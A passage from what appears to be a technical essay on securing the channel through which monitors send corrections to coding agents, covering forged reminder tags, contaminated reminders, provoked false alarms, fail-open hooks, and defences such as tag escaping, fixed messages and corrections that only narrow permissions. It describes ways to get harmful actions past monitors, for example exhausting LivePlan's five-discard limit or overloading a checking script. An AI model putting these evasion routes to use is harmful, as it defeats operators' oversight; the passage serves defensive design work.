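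Developers can contaminate the channel by accident too. Anthropic suggests using Claude Code's reminders to pass on external data, such as open issues assigned to the user. If outsiders can write those issues, a script that copies them into a reminder also copies any text planted there. That text can return when the user resumes the session, because Claude Code replays most saved reminders without running the scripts again.

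### Provocation

An outsider who only wants the agent to fail may not need it to obey anything, because planted material can cause the monitor to correct an agent that is working well. For example, a test that fails differently each time could keep the refund agent in one phase long enough to trigger LivePlan's rules. A monitor that uses a language model might correct the agent because a document wrongly says that its approach violates policy.

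Needless corrections can do damage even without an attacker, as in the *MENTOR* run where a safety check blocked every tool call. An attacker would have to cause such failures on purpose, which should be easier if the monitor's rules are public.

Limits on corrections reduce the harm, but attackers can exploit them. LivePlan allows at most five discards in a row, so someone who can provoke five false alarms may get a harmful action past the rules. A monitor with a cooldown, such as *AgentTether*, could similarly miss a harmful step that comes soon after a provoked message. Neither system was built to resist deliberate attacks, and these examples don't show that the limits fail in ordinary use, but they are a reason not to limit corrections of dangerous actions in this way.

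The same choice arises when the monitor breaks down. If a checking script fails or times out in Claude Code, the action normally goes ahead, although developers can set most hooks to block it instead. A very large or malformed file might overload the script, and then the action goes unchecked under the normal setting or the agent stalls under the stricter one. Blocking is safer for an action that could delete the customer database, while carrying on makes more sense for reading a file.

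### Why obedience is valuable to an attacker

Much of the work on steering messages aims to make agents follow them more reliably, but the more reliably an agent obeys a channel, the more a forged message there is worth. Let $h$ be the share of runs in which a genuine correction would help, $G$ the gain if the agent follows it, $f$ the share of runs with a forged or contaminated correction, and $L$ the loss if the agent follows that. The average value of the channel per run is

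$$V = b_g h G - b_f f L,$$

where $b_g$ and $b_f$ are the chances that the agent obeys a genuine and a false correction.

If the agent can't tell the two apart, $b_g$ and $b_f$ are equal, and obedience increases the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. Suppose genuine corrections can rescue one run in ten, each worth one unit, and one run in a thousand contains a false correction that would cost 500 units, perhaps by leaking the customer database. With perfect obedience,

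$$V = 0.1 \times 1 - 0.001 \times 500 = -0.4,$$

so the operator would be better off without the monitor, even though genuine corrections are a hundred times as common as false ones. Attackers also respond to incentives, and $f$ will probably grow as obedience makes forgery more profitable.

A defence can help the agent tell false corrections from genuine ones, keep false ones out of the channel, or limit the damage when one gets through. No single defence deals with all three attacks.

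| Defence | Imitation | Contamination | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate message role | Makes forgery much harder | No help, and may make it worse | No help |
| Removing look-alike tags | Stops exact copies | No help | No help |
| Fixed messages | Little help | Stops the monitor repeating a request | No help |
| A monitor that sees only structured facts | No help | Keeps planted text from the monitor | Some help |
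| Corrections that can only narrow permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No help |

### A separate role for corrections

Anthropic launched a channel that is harder to forge on 28 May 2026. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that an operator can add a message with the role "system" partway through a conversation. Claude treats this message as coming from the operator and gives it priority over the user. The role is a separate field in the request, so text in a bug report can't acquire it by imitating a tag.

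That protection depends on what the harness puts in the field. Anthropic warns developers never to copy raw tool output, retrieved documents or web pages into a system message, because this would give the text the operator's authority. A contaminated correction breaks that rule indirectly. It would also override the operator's original instructions wherever the two conflict, because later system messages take precedence over earlier ones.

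The system role can also make a genuine correction less effective. During a task, a system message usually comes right after a tool result, where Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may treat it as untrusted text and ignore it. Anthropic attributes this to their training to resist injection through tool results, the same training that protects them from false corrections. For these models, it advises developers to put a user's new request in the user turn but still send harness notices, such as reminders, as system messages.

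The wording of a reminder involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic advises developers to write reminders as facts, because text that looks like a system command can trigger Claude's defences against injection, and Claude then shows it to the user instead of acting on it. So "`refunds.py` has not changed since step 2" is better than an order to stop reading. But an attacker can also phrase a false claim as a fact. For example, a claim that the agent is working on a test copy of the database could lead it to delete the real one.

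A new option lets operators limit how long a bad message lasts by marking a system message to disappear once the next user message arrives. Anthropic counts a message containing only tool results as a user message, so during a task the correction lasts for about one step. This keeps an old reminder from distracting the agent later, but it can't undo what the agent did while the message was visible.

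### Filtering tags and text

A harness can also disable imitation tags before the model reads them. When a script's reminder contains a system-reminder tag, Claude Code escapes the tag's opening bracket so the text can't close the real reminder and start a new one. Anthropic documents this only for text from scripts. A harness that relies on reminder tags should do the same to every tool result.

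Filtering out forged tags has a small drawback. An agent that edits the harness's own code may need to see the exact tag, and if the filter replaces the tag carelessly, the agent could write the replacement into the file. Filtering also depends on recognising the forgery, and a model may accept an approximate copy of the tag that the filter misses.

*Intercepting prompt injection at the syscall level* describes one developer's filter, which scans files as Claude reads them and puts a warning above suspicious text. Its first layer uses 24 patterns for known attacks, including fake system tags. Because the filter adds a warning instead of removing text, the agent can still study the original file. But fixed patterns miss new wording, and harmless security documents that quote attacks could trigger the filter repeatedly.

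The harness must also control who can create genuine reminders. A project's settings file can contain scripts for Claude Code, and developers often share that file with the code. Someone who can change the repository may therefore be able to add a script that creates genuine reminders. Anthropic lets administrators block scripts from user and project settings, which prevents this but also stops teams from adding their own monitors.

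### Fixed messages and structured facts

With fixed messages, the monitor chooses from a list that people wrote beforehand. An attacker who controls the choice can make it send the wrong message but cannot add a request to copy a database. Wink's observer already names the kind of misbehaviour as well as writing free-text advice, so the harness could discard the advice and use the verdict to pick a message. There are three classes of misbehaviour, and any combination may apply, so only $2^3 = 8$ verdicts are possible.

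However, fixed messages helped agents less than tailored advice in LivePlan's tests. A compromise is to write a fixed message with blanks for the harness to fill. The message about opening `refunds.py` four times needs only a file name and a count, which ordinary code can supply. File names can also contain planted text, so the harness should check them or use a number instead.

Restricting what the monitor reads protects it at an earlier stage. The harness could give the monitor a record such as "read file 17, fourth time, file unchanged, no tests run", with no text from the file. Anything in the file written to persuade the monitor, including false accusations against the agent, would then never reach it. An attacker could still provoke corrections by making a tool fail repeatedly, because those failures would appear in the record.

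Such a monitor can detect a loop or a missing test but not a misunderstanding about tax. Wang and colleagues criticised LivePlan's rules for the same limitation, which matters more for stronger agents if they loop less and make subtler mistakes. An operator could combine the two kinds of monitor by letting the one that reads everything choose which fixed message to send and using ordinary code to check the facts behind each choice.

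### Corrections that can only narrow

The most useful protection against a severe loss is a rule that a correction may restrict what the agent is allowed to do but never extend it. Let $A_t$ be the set of actions the harness permits at step $t$, and $C_t$ the set that a correction would allow. After the correction, the harness permits only

$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cap C_t,$$

the actions in both sets. This can never be larger than $A_t$, so no series of corrections can add a permission the agent didn't have at the start.

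The harness has to enforce this itself, because an agent that believes a false correction may also believe that it has new permissions. If the refund agent never had permission to send data outside the company, the harness will refuse the upload even if the monitor recommends it. In the earlier example, if the worst result of a false correction were a wasted day's work costing five units, the channel's value would rise from −0.4 to

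$$0.1 \times 1 - 0.001 \times 5 = 0.095.$$

The rule limits permissions but still allows advice, so Wink's message about running `activate.sh` would be acceptable if the agent already had permission to run that script.

Anthropic's system role doesn't impose this limit. Operators can use it to withdraw a tool partway through a task, add one, or grant standing consent to an expensive activity. A developer who sends a monitor's corrections through the role should therefore let the monitor's software withdraw tools but not add them, and should let only a person or a separate program grant new permissions.

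Narrowing the channel still allows some dangerous requests. The refund agent must be able to edit code, so a contaminated correction could lead it to remove a security check from a file it is allowed to change. Independent tests and code review protect against that better than any rule about the channel.

The rule also makes a mistaken restriction hard to reverse. If planted material causes the monitor to withdraw the editing tool, no later correction can restore it, and the agent can't fix the tax bug. The harness should then call in a person who can see the correction and what the monitor was reading when it sent it.
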